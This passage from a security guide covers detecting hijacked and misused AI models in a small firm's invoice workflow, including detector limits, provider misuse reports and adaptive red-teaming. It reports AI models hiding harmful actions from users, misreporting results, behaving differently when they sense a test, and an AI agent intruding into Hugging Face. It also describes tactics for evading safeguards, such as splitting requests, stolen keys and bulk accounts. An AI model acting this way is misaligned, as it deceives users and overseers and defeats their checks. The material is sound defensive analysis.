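Detectors can also learn patterns unrelated to hijacking. When Zavrak let the same tasks appear in both the training and test sessions, the score for tool names and other basic details rose from 0.64 to 0.90, because the detector had partly learned to recognise the tasks. Even the better scores with full text may be too high. All the attacked sessions came from one model and the unattacked ones from eight, so a detector could raise its score by recognising that model's typical behaviour. An earlier detector that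 Zavrak cites raised false alarms on 66.7 percent of harmless data.

### Where detection fails

All four methods need something definite to compare an action with, and a request that permits many actions gives them little to use. The firm can make the request more specific before the assistant opens any mail. For example, the application could use the firm's own orders to list the invoices expected that morning, and the manager could tick the ones to pay.

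A harmful action may also resemble part of the task. When attackers revised their texts to get past AttriGuard, they succeeded only in getting the assistant to visit a particular website. They just had to mention that the site had more information, which made the visit seem a reasonable part of the job. In the office, a forged amount on the paper invoice would look just as reasonable, so the firm still needs to compare invoices with its order records.

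A detector that monitors only tool calls cannot catch attacks that work through the assistant's written reply. Zhu and colleagues examined 66 attacks that got past MELON and found that 73 percent worked this way, for instance by persuading the user to buy something expensive.

Honest content causes the opposite problem. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) points out that real tool results are full of requests that did not come from the user, such as a newsletter telling its readers to register for an event. The paper studies probes, which are small classifiers that check a model's internal activity for signs of an injection. A firm can use probes if it hosts an open model itself, but not if it rents a model whose internals it cannot see.

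#### Can the same text fool the detector?

The text that hijacks an assistant can also manipulate a detector that is itself a language model. Attackers tried this against AttriGuard by including instructions in their text to leave it unchanged during rewriting. The instructions failed, which He and colleagues attribute to each checking model's narrow task and limited input. This result is encouraging, but other wording might still work.

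*AgentVisor* (Ying, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids much of the risk by keeping outside content away from the checking model, as Anthropic's auto mode does. That model receives the standing instructions, the user's request, the proposed call and a structured record of earlier calls with short summaries of their results. It checks whether the tool suits the assistant's role, whether the call serves the request and whether the arguments match what the user specified. Ying and colleagues report an average attack success rate of 0.65 percent and a 1.45 percent loss of usefulness.

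As with auto mode, the checking model therefore has little basis for judging the Lindner payment if the manager asked for all the morning's invoices. The summaries could also include some of the attacker's words, depending on how the system writes them.

When AgentVisor rejects a call, it returns the reason and gives the assistant one chance to correct the call. The corrected call then runs without another check. For a payment, the firm should send the corrected call through both the detector and the gate again.

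### When to block, pause or log

A detector should only make the gate stricter. It can turn "allow" into "ask" or "block", but if it finds nothing suspicious, the gate's rules must still apply. Otherwise an attacker who fools the detector also gets past the rules.

Blocking makes sense when the request is narrow, the action clearly falls outside it, and a mistake would be hard to undo. If the manager asked only for the paper invoice, a payment to Lindner meets all these conditions. Blocking the single call is usually better than ending the whole task. During the attack in the table, GPT-4o completed 33 percent of users' tasks under MELON, which ends the task, and 70 percent under Task Shield, which lets the assistant continue.

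The assistant should pause and ask the user when the detector finds an action suspicious but the user can probably resolve the doubt, as with the Lindner payment under the vaguer request. He et al. also suggest asking the user instead of blocking the action on long tasks, where false alarms are more likely. These questions should count towards the firm's cap on confirmation requests.

Logging alone is enough for actions that do little harm, such as saving a draft. Logging is also a sensible first stage for any new detector, as it is for a new gate, before the firm lets the detector block or pause anything.

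Profiles of whole sessions mostly belong in this category too. Zavrak's detector works only on complete sessions, so it suits audits and investigations better than stopping a payment in progress. But few invoices need to be paid within a minute. If the firm holds the assistant's payments until the afternoon, such a detector can flag the Lindner payment before the money leaves the bank.

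## Detect users who misuse the assistant

Most tests for a hijacked assistant compare its actions with the user's request. That doesn't help when the request itself is the problem. The dishonest clerk logs in with a password and a phone code, orders a payment that the clerk may order, and gets exactly that payment:

```
08:52  register  clerk-2 adds account "...6093" for Brandt Paper
09:04  request   clerk-2: "Pay today's invoice from Brandt Paper"
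09:04  call      pay_invoice("Brandt Paper", "...6093", 480.00)
09:04  gate      allow
```

Each line looks normal on its own, but it is odd for the same person to enter a new account and have money sent to it twelve minutes later. The first line comes from the supplier register, which the assistant cannot edit, so the firm will notice the pattern only if it reads the two logs together.

The model's provider also looks for misuse. It has no access to the register, so the clerk's request looks like any other invoice, but it serves many customers and can notice when fifty new accounts all send the same strange request. Much of the public evidence on detecting misuse comes from the threat reports of three providers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. These describe misuse that somebody caught, so they are a poor guide to how much goes unnoticed.

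### What providers look for

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an earlier one in detail. Between them, the two reports contain examples of all the main signals, and it is easy to think of honest users who would produce each one:

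| Signal | What Anthropic saw | Honest users who look similar |
|---|---|---|
| Content of a request | A grant application for research that would make a virus spread more easily | Scientists developing a vaccine |
| Sequence of requests | Scanning a network, then collecting passwords, then copying data | A security company testing a client's network |
| Volume | Thousands of requests, several per second | A software company running many coding assistants |
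| Timing | A new account that exchanged tens of thousands of messages within days | A start-up launching a product |
| Links between accounts | Logins through the same relay servers as a group of banned accounts | Customers of the same privacy service |

Providers combine several signals to detect misuse. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) describes how Anthropic scores suspected hackers from 0 to 100. Up to 35 points depend on the person, including how clear their intent is, how skilled they seem and how they try to avoid detection. Up to 35 more depend on how much the model could help with the harm, and up to 30 on the actual or potential damage.

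They applied the score to 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned between March 2025 and March 2026. All of these accounts had already been judged malicious, so the exercise shows how to rank attackers by risk, which is easier than finding them among honest users.

An account's technical skill and the number of attack techniques it used were both only weakly correlated with the rest of its risk score (0.28 and 0.27, where 1 would be a perfect correlation). The espionage group scored the full 100 with 30 techniques, while several low-risk accounts used more than 30. The purpose of the techniques mattered more. The 54 accounts that used the model to move from machine to machine inside a network averaged 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts, although the scoring also gives such activity extra weight.

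Attackers can fake some signals once they know about them. According to Krebs on Security, the hackers in the video of the Instagram takeovers connected through an internet address in or near the target's home town, so a check for logins from unfamiliar places would have found nothing unusual. By Meta's dates, attackers misused the support tool for 44 days, from April 17 to May 31.

### From a flag to a suspension

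Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* outlines the company's procedure, and other providers' probably look much the same:

1. Software flags a request, a session or an account, or somebody outside the company sends a tip.
2. An investigator reads the activity to find out what the user was doing and how.
3. Where the evidence allows, the investigator works out who is behind it.
4. The company bans the accounts.
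5. It uses what it learned to improve the software that raises the flags.

Google likewise counters abuse of its Gemini models with classifiers, protections inside the model and the disabling of accounts.

Besides banning users, Anthropic blocks single requests and can require a user it suspects to prove their identity, in which case it bans only those who fail. If a detector flags the clerk's payment, their firm can respond more gently by holding it until the afternoon and phoning Brandt Paper, because an alarm alone doesn't justify accusing an employee of fraud.

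The espionage case shows roughly how long the procedure takes. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its coding assistant, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organisations. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsored the group, which got into a handful of its targets. The attackers had told the model that they worked for security companies and were testing defences. This worked for a while, but their sustained activity eventually gave them away. Investigators then took ten days to map the operation and banned accounts as they found them, so some accounts may have kept working for part of that time. Anthropic doesn't say when the campaign began, so we can't tell how long the group had gone unnoticed.

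Investigators may wait before banning an account, because a ban alerts the attacker and they may then lose the chance to find the other accounts involved. A firm with one suspicious payment faces a different trade-off, because it can stop the payment first and investigate afterwards.

Many investigations begin with information from outside the provider's own systems. Anthropic found a propaganda operation at a radio station in the Central African Republic after a tip from people who investigate the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*, WhatsApp alerted OpenAI to a fraud ring in Cambodia that had used ChatGPT to write to victims and to keep records of its workers' debts. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an inquiry that started with AI-generated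 social media posts and led to a fake think tank.

The firm's equivalent of a tip might be a call from Brandt Paper asking why nobody has paid its invoice. Whoever answers should know to report the call.

### Why most alarms are false

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when misuse is rare. Suppose a provider has 1,000,000 sessions, of which 100 are malicious. Its detector catches 95 percent of the malicious sessions and wrongly flags 1 percent of the honest ones. It raises 95 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than 1 in 100 alarms are correct. A reviewer who spent ten minutes on each alarm would need about 42 working weeks to check them all.

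The general formula is

`share of alarms that are right = p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)`

where p is the share of sessions that are malicious (the base rate), d is the share of those that the detector catches, and f is the false alarm rate. Here p is 0.0001, d is 0.95 and f is 0.01, which gives 0.94 percent.

Catching every malicious session would raise this only to 0.99 percent. Lowering the false alarm rate helps far more:

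| False alarm rate | False alarms | True alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 95 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 95 | 8.7% |
| 0.0095% | 95 | 95 | 50% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 95 | 90% |

Half the alarms are right when the two terms in the denominator are equal, so f = p × d / (1 − p). With these numbers, f is about 0.0095 percent, which means the detector can wrongly flag at most about one honest session in 10,500. The classifier in Anthropic's auto mode, which does a different job, wrongly flagged 0.4 percent of real tool calls. A misuse detector with that rate would raise about 4,000 false alarms here.

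Stefan Axelsson made this argument about computer networks in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). He showed that a detector's usefulness depends mainly on how rarely it raises a false alarm, because honest activity is so much more common than break-ins. Security engineers had tended to judge detectors by how many break-ins they caught.

The figure of 100 malicious sessions is an assumption, and nobody knows the real number. If misuse were ten times as common, still only about 9 percent of the alerts from the detector with a 1 percent false alarm rate would be correct.

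A second detector can check each alarm, but its mistakes are usually related to those of the first. If one detector wrongly flags a security tester's session as an attack, the next probably will too. If the mistakes were unrelated, a second detector that also caught 95 percent and wrongly flagged 1 percent would leave about 90 true alarms and 100 false ones.

At a small firm, an alarm is just as unlikely to be real, but there are far fewer to check. If the office assistant handles 4,000 sessions a year, a 1 percent false alarm rate means 40 false alarms, fewer than one a week, so somebody can check each one. The difficulty is staying attentive, because after thirty false alarms in a row the manager will expect the next one to be false too.

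#### Unusual is not the same as harmful

One popular kind of detector learns what is normal and flags everything else. In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why researchers had built so many of these detectors for computer networks when hardly anyone used them in practice. Part of their answer was that machine learning is much better at recognising things that resemble its examples than at finding something it has never seen. Normal traffic also varies enormously, false alarms take up analysts' time, and a missed attack can do serious damage.

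They also pointed out that such a detector reports only that something is unusual, so an analyst still has to work out whether it is harmful. The same problem arises in an office. When the clerk covers for a colleague on holiday, the clerk will open different mail, pay different suppliers and work odd hours. A detector trained on the clerk's usual habits would correctly flag all of this as abnormal, but the firm would learn nothing useful from it.

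### A harmful aim in harmless pieces

A user can also hide a bad purpose by dividing the work. The espionage group's software broke each attack into small technical jobs, such as looking for weaknesses or checking whether a password worked, and gave them to separate copies of Claude. Each job looked legitimate on its own, and no copy received the whole plan.

Anthropic's 2026 report suggests that this makes a difference. An Iranian user with free accounts asked for parts of a toolkit for spying on people in Iran. Claude refused nine times out of ten when the request was openly malicious, but the safeguards worked less consistently when the user divided the project into what looked like ordinary web development and spread it over later, smaller sessions. A group in Yemen also split up its work on rocket guidance software, and Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of its requests, but not all.

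Sometimes no single request reveals misuse. A Russian buyer used Claude to get around European trade controls, and most of the work was requesting price quotes, drafting tender documents and looking up suppliers. Anthropic admits that such cases are particularly hard to detect because each request seems mundane.

Even a full transcript may not be enough to detect misuse. Over two weeks in April 2026, an operation that ran more than 20 dating apps used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people in conversations with at least 25,000 real people. The instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-play app, and many such apps are legitimate. The deception was in the advertising, which promised that everyone on the service was human, and a reviewer who read only the conversations would not have seen that promise.

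The clerk can also split a fraud into smaller payments. Four payments of 490 euros on four different days stay under both the payment and session limits. To detect them, the firm needs to add up payments by account and by the person who ordered them, over weeks rather than sessions.

### Work that could serve either purpose

Some work is dual-use, meaning it can be beneficial or harmful. Security testers and attackers ask many of the same questions, which made the espionage group's cover story plausible. Reading a request more carefully will not always reveal misuse, because an honest tester could have written the same words.

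Misuse is even harder to detect in biology. Anthropic's 2026 report describes five research projects that could have contributed to biological weapons, though the company says it does not accuse the scientists of intending harm. Its classifiers reliably blocked some of the most dangerous work on its stronger models, but two projects on venoms and toxins, which had plausible medical aims, went ahead largely unhindered. Anthropic had designed these classifiers to stop novices from making known weapons, and the two projects were new research by experts. The company concludes that a classifier cannot both permit the benefits and prevent the harm if it cannot reliably identify the user's intent.

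Anthropic banned the accounts in those two cases for using Claude from countries where it does not offer the service. It relied on its location rule because a user's location was much easier to establish than what the toxins were for. Similarly, the firm may never be able to prove why the clerk changed an account number, but it can easily check whether the clerk phoned the supplier first, as its rules require.

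Providers also try to find out more about the user. Guru and colleagues describe a programme that verifies security professionals so they can keep using Claude for higher-risk work. Anthropic wants something similar for advanced biology. This should reduce false alarms about honest experts, because a verified tester's work no longer has to look harmless. It does little about an expert who passes the checks and then misuses the access, or about the clerk, who passed the firm's checks long ago.

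### Few examples, and they go out of date

A detector that learns from examples needs confirmed cases of misuse, and these are scarce. Guru and colleagues had a year of bans to draw on, but could use only the accounts with enough detail. More importantly, Anthropic's safeguards and investigators had found every one of these accounts, so a detector trained on them will get better at finding similar attackers but won't learn much about the ones Anthropic misses. The firm most likely has no examples of its own.

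Attackers' habits also change. Among the accounts that Guru and colleagues studied, the share with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33 percent in the first six months to 56 percent in the next six. Better detection may explain some of this increase, as they acknowledge, but attackers also began using the model less to build tools beforehand and more during the attack itself. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in November, also reports that attackers are moving from simple prompts to groups of autonomous AI agents.

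Honest users are making the same change, which makes some signals much less useful. In 2025, several operations per second were good evidence that no human was typing, and this helped Anthropic work out how the espionage group operated. That speed is now evidence of very little, because many programmers leave coding assistants running for hours. Four-fifths of the malicious accounts in Guru and colleagues' study used Claude Code, but their risk scores were no different from those of accounts that used only the chat window.

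A detector therefore needs regular retraining. But if the firm keeps updating its model of the clerk's normal behaviour, a clerk who starts with small frauds and slowly increases them can train the detector to classify them as normal.

### Many accounts and several providers

So far, the arithmetic has assumed that a provider can tell which sessions belong together. Serious attackers try to prevent this.

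Users who misuse an assistant can avoid detection by using someone else's account. In spring 2026, an activist hacker attacked European political parties and media for a month using only stolen API keys. The hacker's software switched between keys so that the requests blended in with those of the rightful owners. To the provider, this looks like established customers using the service somewhat more than usual. A key's owner is better placed to notice because they know what the bill should be, so a firm should set a spending limit on its keys and investigate any unexplained rise in spending.

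Another way is to open accounts in bulk. The largest case in Anthropic's report is a campaign of distillation, which means training one model on another's answers to copy its abilities. Anthropic attributes the campaign to the Chinese company Alibaba. At its peak, the campaign sent nearly 3 million requests a day through more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. That averages only about 860 per account, which might not stand out among busy coding assistants. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to another.

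Banned users can also come back. In May 2026, Anthropic removed a service that gave researchers in unsupported countries hidden access to Claude. Its operator returned within days and later changed the service so that biology questions Claude would refuse went to a competitor's more permissive model.

That last step hides part of the evidence from Anthropic. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that such activity is seldom limited to one platform and sometimes involves several models. The dating apps used Claude for conversation, a different company's model to suggest replies for paid human workers, and a third model for pictures, so each provider saw only part of the activity, and that part looked less suspicious than the whole.

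Much of an operation may not involve AI. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October 2026, covers a Russian campaign in Latin America and an Iranian one that used fake journalists. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) explains that the Russian operators ran a sham research centre. Its local staff apparently believed it was genuine, and much of what it published seems to have been their own honest research, so a search of its website for AI-written propaganda would have found little.

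Providers can make up for some of this by sharing information. Anthropic told the other AI companies what it knew about the dating apps, and also told Apple and Google, whose app stores carried them. But sharing more freely also makes it more likely that a false alarm at one company will affect an innocent user at the others.

### What monitoring costs in privacy

In the worked example, reviewers see 9,999 honest sessions for every million sessions. People tell assistants about their health, their colleagues and their plans to change jobs, so this intrudes on their privacy even if the reviewer is discreet. Reviewing an office assistant's sessions also exposes the private affairs of people who write to the firm.

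Anthropic's own report illustrates how much a provider can learn from users' requests. According to the report, two Chinese AI companies, Moonshot and DeepSeek, had secretly passed some of their customers' requests on to Claude. While investigating this, Anthropic saw footage from hundreds of surveillance cameras, a technology company's internal plans and working passwords to a Russian government database. The customers did not know that Anthropic would receive any of it. Western governments may well find this information useful, but Anthropic's access to it should also worry an ordinary business that assumes nobody reads its requests.

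Some customers therefore pay for zero data retention, which means the provider does not store their requests. Hospitals and law firms have good reasons to want this, but the service for researchers in unsupported countries used it to hide what those researchers were working on. Anthropic argues that safe access to advanced biology requires storing at least some data. That seems reasonable for such a dangerous subject, but it would be a poor argument for storing everything everybody writes.

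The firm can often detect misuse with less data than a provider needs. Detecting hijacking requires the text of emails and tool calls, but to detect the clerk's fraud the firm mostly needs ordinary accounting records, such as who added an account, who requested a payment and whether the payment matches an order. It could run its automatic checks on these records alone and let a reviewer open the conversation only after a check has found something. It should also tell employees what it records, which is fair to them and may discourage the clerk from attempting fraud.

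### Looking across sessions

A provider can respond to divided requests by judging accounts instead of sessions. This also raises the share of reviews that find misuse. Suppose the million sessions come from 100,000 accounts with ten sessions each, and ten accounts are responsible for all 100 malicious sessions. The provider uses the same detector as before, but reviews an account only if at least three of its ten sessions raise an alarm. If false alarms occur at random, about 11 honest accounts will reach that threshold, and the ten malicious accounts almost certainly will too. Nearly half of the accounts under review are then malicious, compared with fewer than 1 in 100 sessions before.

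In practice, false alarms can recur in the same accounts. A security tester may trigger one every day, so some honest accounts will reach three within a week. An attacker can also spread the 100 sessions over 100 accounts, with nine innocent sessions in each. The provider then has to link the accounts through shared payment details, servers or wording before it can count their alarms together. Anthropic did this with a French advertising company that ran about 70 fake news sites. The sites looked independent but shared servers, and investigators traced them all to one Claude account.

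#### Summaries in place of transcripts

To look for patterns without reading everyone's conversations, Anthropic has used a system called Clio and a related method, hierarchical summarisation, in which a model summarises conversations and then summarises the summaries. Clio works roughly like this:

1. A model writes a short description of each conversation, leaving out names and other private details.
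2. A program groups similar descriptions.
3. A model writes a label for each group.
4. Analysts look at the groups, and investigate further if one seems suspicious.

In March 2025, Anthropic reported that these methods, together with classifiers, had helped it find and ban several accounts, including one that ran political influence campaigns for paying clients.

This is a sensible compromise, since most people's words never reach a human reader. But software still processes every conversation, and privacy depends on the model leaving out the right details. The method also works best for misuse that many sessions have in common. A group of one would identify the person in it, so a system that protects privacy has to hide very small groups, including that of a lone fraudster like the clerk. Even if the summary were visible, it might not reveal the fraud, because "user asks assistant to pay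 a supplier's invoice" is a fair description of the clerk's session.

### Tracing an agent to its account holder

Unlike the provider, the victims of misuse can often see the harm but not who is behind it. In 2026, an AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack without knowing where it came from. OpenAI had separately noticed odd behaviour in one of its tests, and it became clear that the agent was OpenAI's only when the two investigations were connected.

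Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, propose a way to make this connection quickly. It relies on the fact that most capable agents send what they read to a model provider, which records it against an account. Suppose an unknown agent keeps sending the firm fake invoices:

1. The firm reports this to an authorised body, such as the police or an email provider's abuse team.
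2. That body arranges a reply to the agent that contains a canary, a distinctive marker such as an unusual reference code.
3. The agent passes the reply to its model, so the code enters the provider's log.
4. The authorised body gives the provider the code and the few minutes in which the agent probably read it.
5. The provider searches its log for that period and finds the session and the account.

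The canary contains no instructions, so it does not depend on manipulating the agent. Because the period is short, far fewer innocent sessions could match by accident.

A careful criminal could remove the code by having software rewrite every message before the model receives it. To counter this, Chocron and colleagues use semantic canaries, which are markers built into the content that the agent needs for its task. On a phone call, the marker might be a particular combination of topic and tone. If the software removes it, the agent can no longer identify what the conversation is about and performs badly. In their tests on real agents, exact codes were almost always found when nobody tried to hide them, and semantic canaries held up well against attempts at evasion.

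This would also help honest owners. If someone hijacked the office assistant and used it to send spam, the recipients could have the provider warn the firm, which might not know about the hijacking.

The method identifies an account, which may not belong to the person misusing the assistant. If the key was stolen, the search leads to the key's owner. If access came through a reseller, it leads to a relay, and one relay in Anthropic's report served more than a dozen unrelated customers. The search finds nothing if the provider keeps no log or if the criminal runs an open model at home, a case that Chocron and colleagues exclude from their scope. The method also creates a new power to find out who is behind an agent, which some governments would like to use against critics. The proposal requires providers to accept only authorised requests, limit their number and keep a record for auditors,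 but whether these safeguards are enough depends on who authorises the requests.

### Reading the model's internal activity

Providers can also use probes to check the model's internal activity for signs of misuse. Guru and colleagues say Anthropic has expanded its probes to cover the behaviour of high-risk attackers.

The dating apps suggest that monitoring a model's reasoning could reveal problems that other methods miss. In a few of the conversations that Anthropic sampled, the model identified the harm in its written reasoning, for example when a user mentioned a serious illness, but stayed in character anyway. A monitor that read only the replies would have missed this, while one that also read the reasoning could have raised an alarm.

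In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic writes that methods for translating a model's internal activity into text are becoming the basis of the company's production monitors. Lindsey's team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. They must also meet the same standard as any other detector. A probe that wrongly flags 1 percent of honest sessions would still raise 9,999 false alarms per million sessions.

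Better probes would not solve every case either, because these monitors can find only what the model has detected. When an attacker divides the work among separate copies of the model, each copy may have no information about the overall purpose. The clerk's request contains a supplier's name, an account that matches the register and an ordinary amount. The model's activity could not reveal that the account belongs to the clerk's accomplice, because the clerk did not include that information.

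## Test whether the defences hold

The firm now has a gate, provenance labels, logins, confirmation prompts and detectors. Any of these can fail without anyone noticing, as some of Yu and colleagues' email rules did, so the firm has to attack its own assistant to find the faults.

### What to measure

Most tests of a defence report its attack success rate, the share of attempted manipulations that end in the attacker's intended action. A defence can get this to zero by blocking everything, so the firm needs several measures from the same version of the assistant:

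| Measure | How to count it | What it misses on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | Attempts that end in the attacker's action, out of all attempts | A misleading sentence counts the same as a stolen 500 euros |
| Severity of harm | The worst action in each attempt, scored from 0 to 10 | A low average can hide a rare disaster |
| Legitimate tasks completed | Ordinary tasks finished correctly, with and without the defences | A capable model may find a way around a false alarm, which hides the alarm |
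| False alarm rate | Legitimate actions or sessions that the defences flag or block, out of all legitimate ones | Blocking an urgent payment counts the same as blocking a draft |
| Delay | Time from request to result, including any wait for a person | The result may be wrong |

A defence can look very different once severity is taken into account. With hardened argument checks in place, the simulated hijacked model in the experiment by Aljumaily and colleagues did something unauthorised in 62 percent of episodes, but something rated 8 or higher for severity in only 8 percent. The firm should check the share of severe actions as well as the average, because one emptied bank account matters more than many unwanted drafts.

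Wang and colleagues tested eight defences, and none was trustworthy, useful and fast at the same time. If a vendor advertises figures for only one of these qualities, the firm should ask for figures on the other two.

### Check what really happened

The assistant's own account of what it did is poor evidence. In a three-week competition run by the security firm Gray Swan, an attack counted only if the assistant carried out the harmful action and hid it from the user. A tester who read only the assistants' replies would therefore have missed the successful attacks. The 464 participants made more than 272,000 attempts against 13 models, in 41 scenarios that included email assistants and shopping bots. About 3 percent of the attempts (8,648) succeeded.

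An assistant may also make the opposite mistake and report that it sent a file when the mail server rejected the message. Zhao and colleagues built LivePI around real accounts partly because a simulated mailbox may not capture details such as contacts, attachments, authorisation and actual delivery.

The firm should count successful attacks in the systems where the actions take effect, such as a test bank's list of transfers, the mail server's record of sent messages and the supplier register. It should also record calls that the gate blocked, since these show how often an attack got past the model and only the gate stopped it.

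The person or program that judges whether an attack succeeded should not rely on the defence under test. If the gate misreads a disguised account number and the judging program uses the same code, both will miss the attack. Aljumaily and colleagues kept their judging program separate from every defence and compared its verdicts with labels that people had assigned.

### How far a small risk adds up

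If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

`1 − (1 − p)^n`

If each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.01, an attacker who makes n = 100 independent attempts has a 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 percent, chance of succeeding at least once. The chance reaches 50 percent after 69 attempts. A defence that stops 99 percent of attacks is therefore much weaker than it sounds, because a hundred emails cost almost nothing to send.

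Real attempts are not independent, which can change the result substantially. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Gray Swan's results for a model from 2025. A single strong attack succeeded 4.7 percent of the time, ten attempts 33.6 percent, and 100 attempts 63 percent. The formula for independent attempts would predict 38 percent after ten attempts and 99 percent after 100.

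The most likely reason is that some situations are much easier to attack than others. Suppose an attack works on one attempt in ten against one kind of task and never against nine other kinds. The average is 1 percent per attempt. After 100 attempts on each task, the attack will almost certainly have worked against the weak one, so the average success rate is about 10 percent, rather than the 63 percent expected if all the tasks were equally vulnerable. The firm is still exposed if paying invoices is the weak task, so it should report results for each task as well as the average.

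Attackers also learn from their failures, so their later attempts are more likely to succeed than their first. The formula is a useful warning about persistent attackers, but it cannot replace a test in which someone attacks the system repeatedly.

### What a score of zero means

Suppose the firm tries 300 attacks and none succeeds. The true success rate could still be above zero. To find the highest rate reasonably consistent with this result, the firm can solve

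`(1 − p)^300 = 0.05`

which gives p ≈ 0.01. If the true rate were 1 percent, the firm would still have about a 5 percent chance of seeing no successes in 300 trials. Statisticians express this by saying that the upper limit is about 1 percent at 95 percent confidence. A handy approximation for any clean test is 3 divided by the number of trials.

A defence that stopped all 300 test attacks could still have a true failure rate of 1 percent, which would give an attacker who sends 100 emails a 63 percent chance of getting at least one through. To be 95 percent confident that 100 independent attempts have at most a 10 percent chance of any success, the firm would need to run about 2,840 trials without a failure.

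The same arithmetic applies to published results. Anthropic found that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, but that result is consistent with attacks succeeding in up to about 2.3 percent of similar scenarios. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly cautions that observing no failures in the company's alignment tests does not establish reliability across settings.

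Failure rates based on a small number of failures are also uncertain. In tests by Aljumaily and colleagues, 12 of 156 attacks (7.7 percent) got past the strictest gate. Applying their method for calculating confidence intervals gives a plausible range of 4.5 to 13 percent for the true rate.

All this assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the attacks the assistant will face. Running ten attacks 30 times each gives 300 results, but they mostly measure the defence against those ten attacks. Another 30 runs of each would add almost no information about how well the defence stops a different attack.

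### Why fixed attacks mislead

A real attacker can see that an attack failed and change it, but the attacks in a fixed set stay the same whatever the defence. Attacks designed or revised in response to a defence are called adaptive attacks.

Adaptive attacks can succeed far more often than a defence's original results suggest. Aljumaily and colleagues report that Nasr and colleagues (2025) used such attacks to get past twelve recent defences. The attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of them, although the success rates originally reported for most of the defences were near zero. Aljumaily and colleagues also cite Zhan and colleagues, who got past eight defences for assistants more than half the time, and Jia and colleagues, who defeated two defences that train a model to separate instructions from data.

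These results apply most directly to defences that rely on a model to resist or recognise an attack. They don't show that persuasive wording can get a payment to an unlisted account past a fixed rule. But attackers can also adapt to a rule-based check by looking for a disguised command argument that it parses incorrectly or a harmful action that it permits.

In later evaluations, adaptive attacks on AttriGuard and on the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode were far less successful. However, AttriGuard's developers tested it themselves, and neither result shows what a different attacker would achieve with more time.

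The firm should choose someone who did not build the defences to run its own adaptive test. It should tell the tester how the defences work, show them what the gate blocked and let them revise their attacks. A former employee or a patient attacker may learn the same things, so keeping the design secret from the tester would make the result look better than it should. The firm should also withhold some attacks from the people who maintain the defences, so that they don't tune the rules to the test.

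#### When the model recognises the test

A model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43 percent of the transcripts from Anthropic's behavioural audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model's internal activity suggested that it treated the situation as a test and that this affected a substantive choice. The figure for the earlier Opus 5 was 32 percent.

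These were not prompt-injection tests, and cheema mainly complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the model's awareness of being tested changed its behaviour, or in which direction. If a model is more cautious during tests, the firm's measured attack success rate will be too low. The firm can reduce this problem by planting its attacks among copies of ordinary mail, with names and private details changed, instead of putting one strange message in an otherwise empty mailbox. The gate does not have this problem, because it applies the same rules in tests as in normal use.

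### What two common benchmarks leave out

A benchmark lets researchers compare defences on the same cases. AgentDojo, which many of the defence papers use, originally had 97 ordinary tasks and 629 security cases. Each security case combines a task, such as paying a bill, with an instruction planted in something the assistant reads while doing it. Some later studies, including the AttriGuard study, used a larger version.

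AgentDojo is a good place to start because it is public and measures usefulness as well as security. But its tools are simulated, and most of its tasks can be planned from the user's request alone. Wang and colleagues built AgentPI partly to address the second limitation. AgentDojo's standard attacks are also becoming outdated. Those in its Slack tasks failed against the models that Zhou and colleagues tested, even without security rules. If no attacks succeed when a defence is tested with such a model, the defence may have contributed nothing.

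The Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark, from Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute, draws its cases from a public competition in which people submitted 1.8 million attacks against several leading assistants. According to Zhao and colleagues, it covers breaches of confidentiality, conflicting objectives, prohibited content and prohibited actions, such as unauthorised payments. Attacks refined against strong models are a harder test than a few fixed templates.

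Most of ART is private so that developers can't train on it and criminals can't copy it. The firm therefore cannot run the full benchmark on its own assistant. The small public part contains only attacks that don't work on leading models. ART's overall score also covers both writing prohibited content and taking prohibited actions, so it doesn't measure the chance that an assistant will misuse a payment tool.

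Neither benchmark includes the firm's supplier register, payment limits or clerk. They can help the firm choose a model or a type of defence, but they can't show whether its own gate works.

### How current models perform

AI companies publish test results in system cards, documents that accompany a new model. These are hard to compare because each company chooses its own tests. VentureBeat examined what several companies had published about models released by spring 2026:

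| Company and model | Injection tests published | Attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Opus 4.8 | Tool use, coding, computer use and a browser | 1, 10 and 100 on ART; 1 and 200 for coding and computer use |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Connectors to outside services, with known attacks | A single score |
| Google, Gemini 3.x | None | None |

The safeguards in use matter as much as the number of attempts. VentureBeat's headline figure of 31 percent for Anthropic's browser agent was from before safeguards engaged. A firm that builds its own assistant on the same model may not get the safeguards in Anthropic's product, so it should find out whether the figure with or without safeguards applies to what it is buying.

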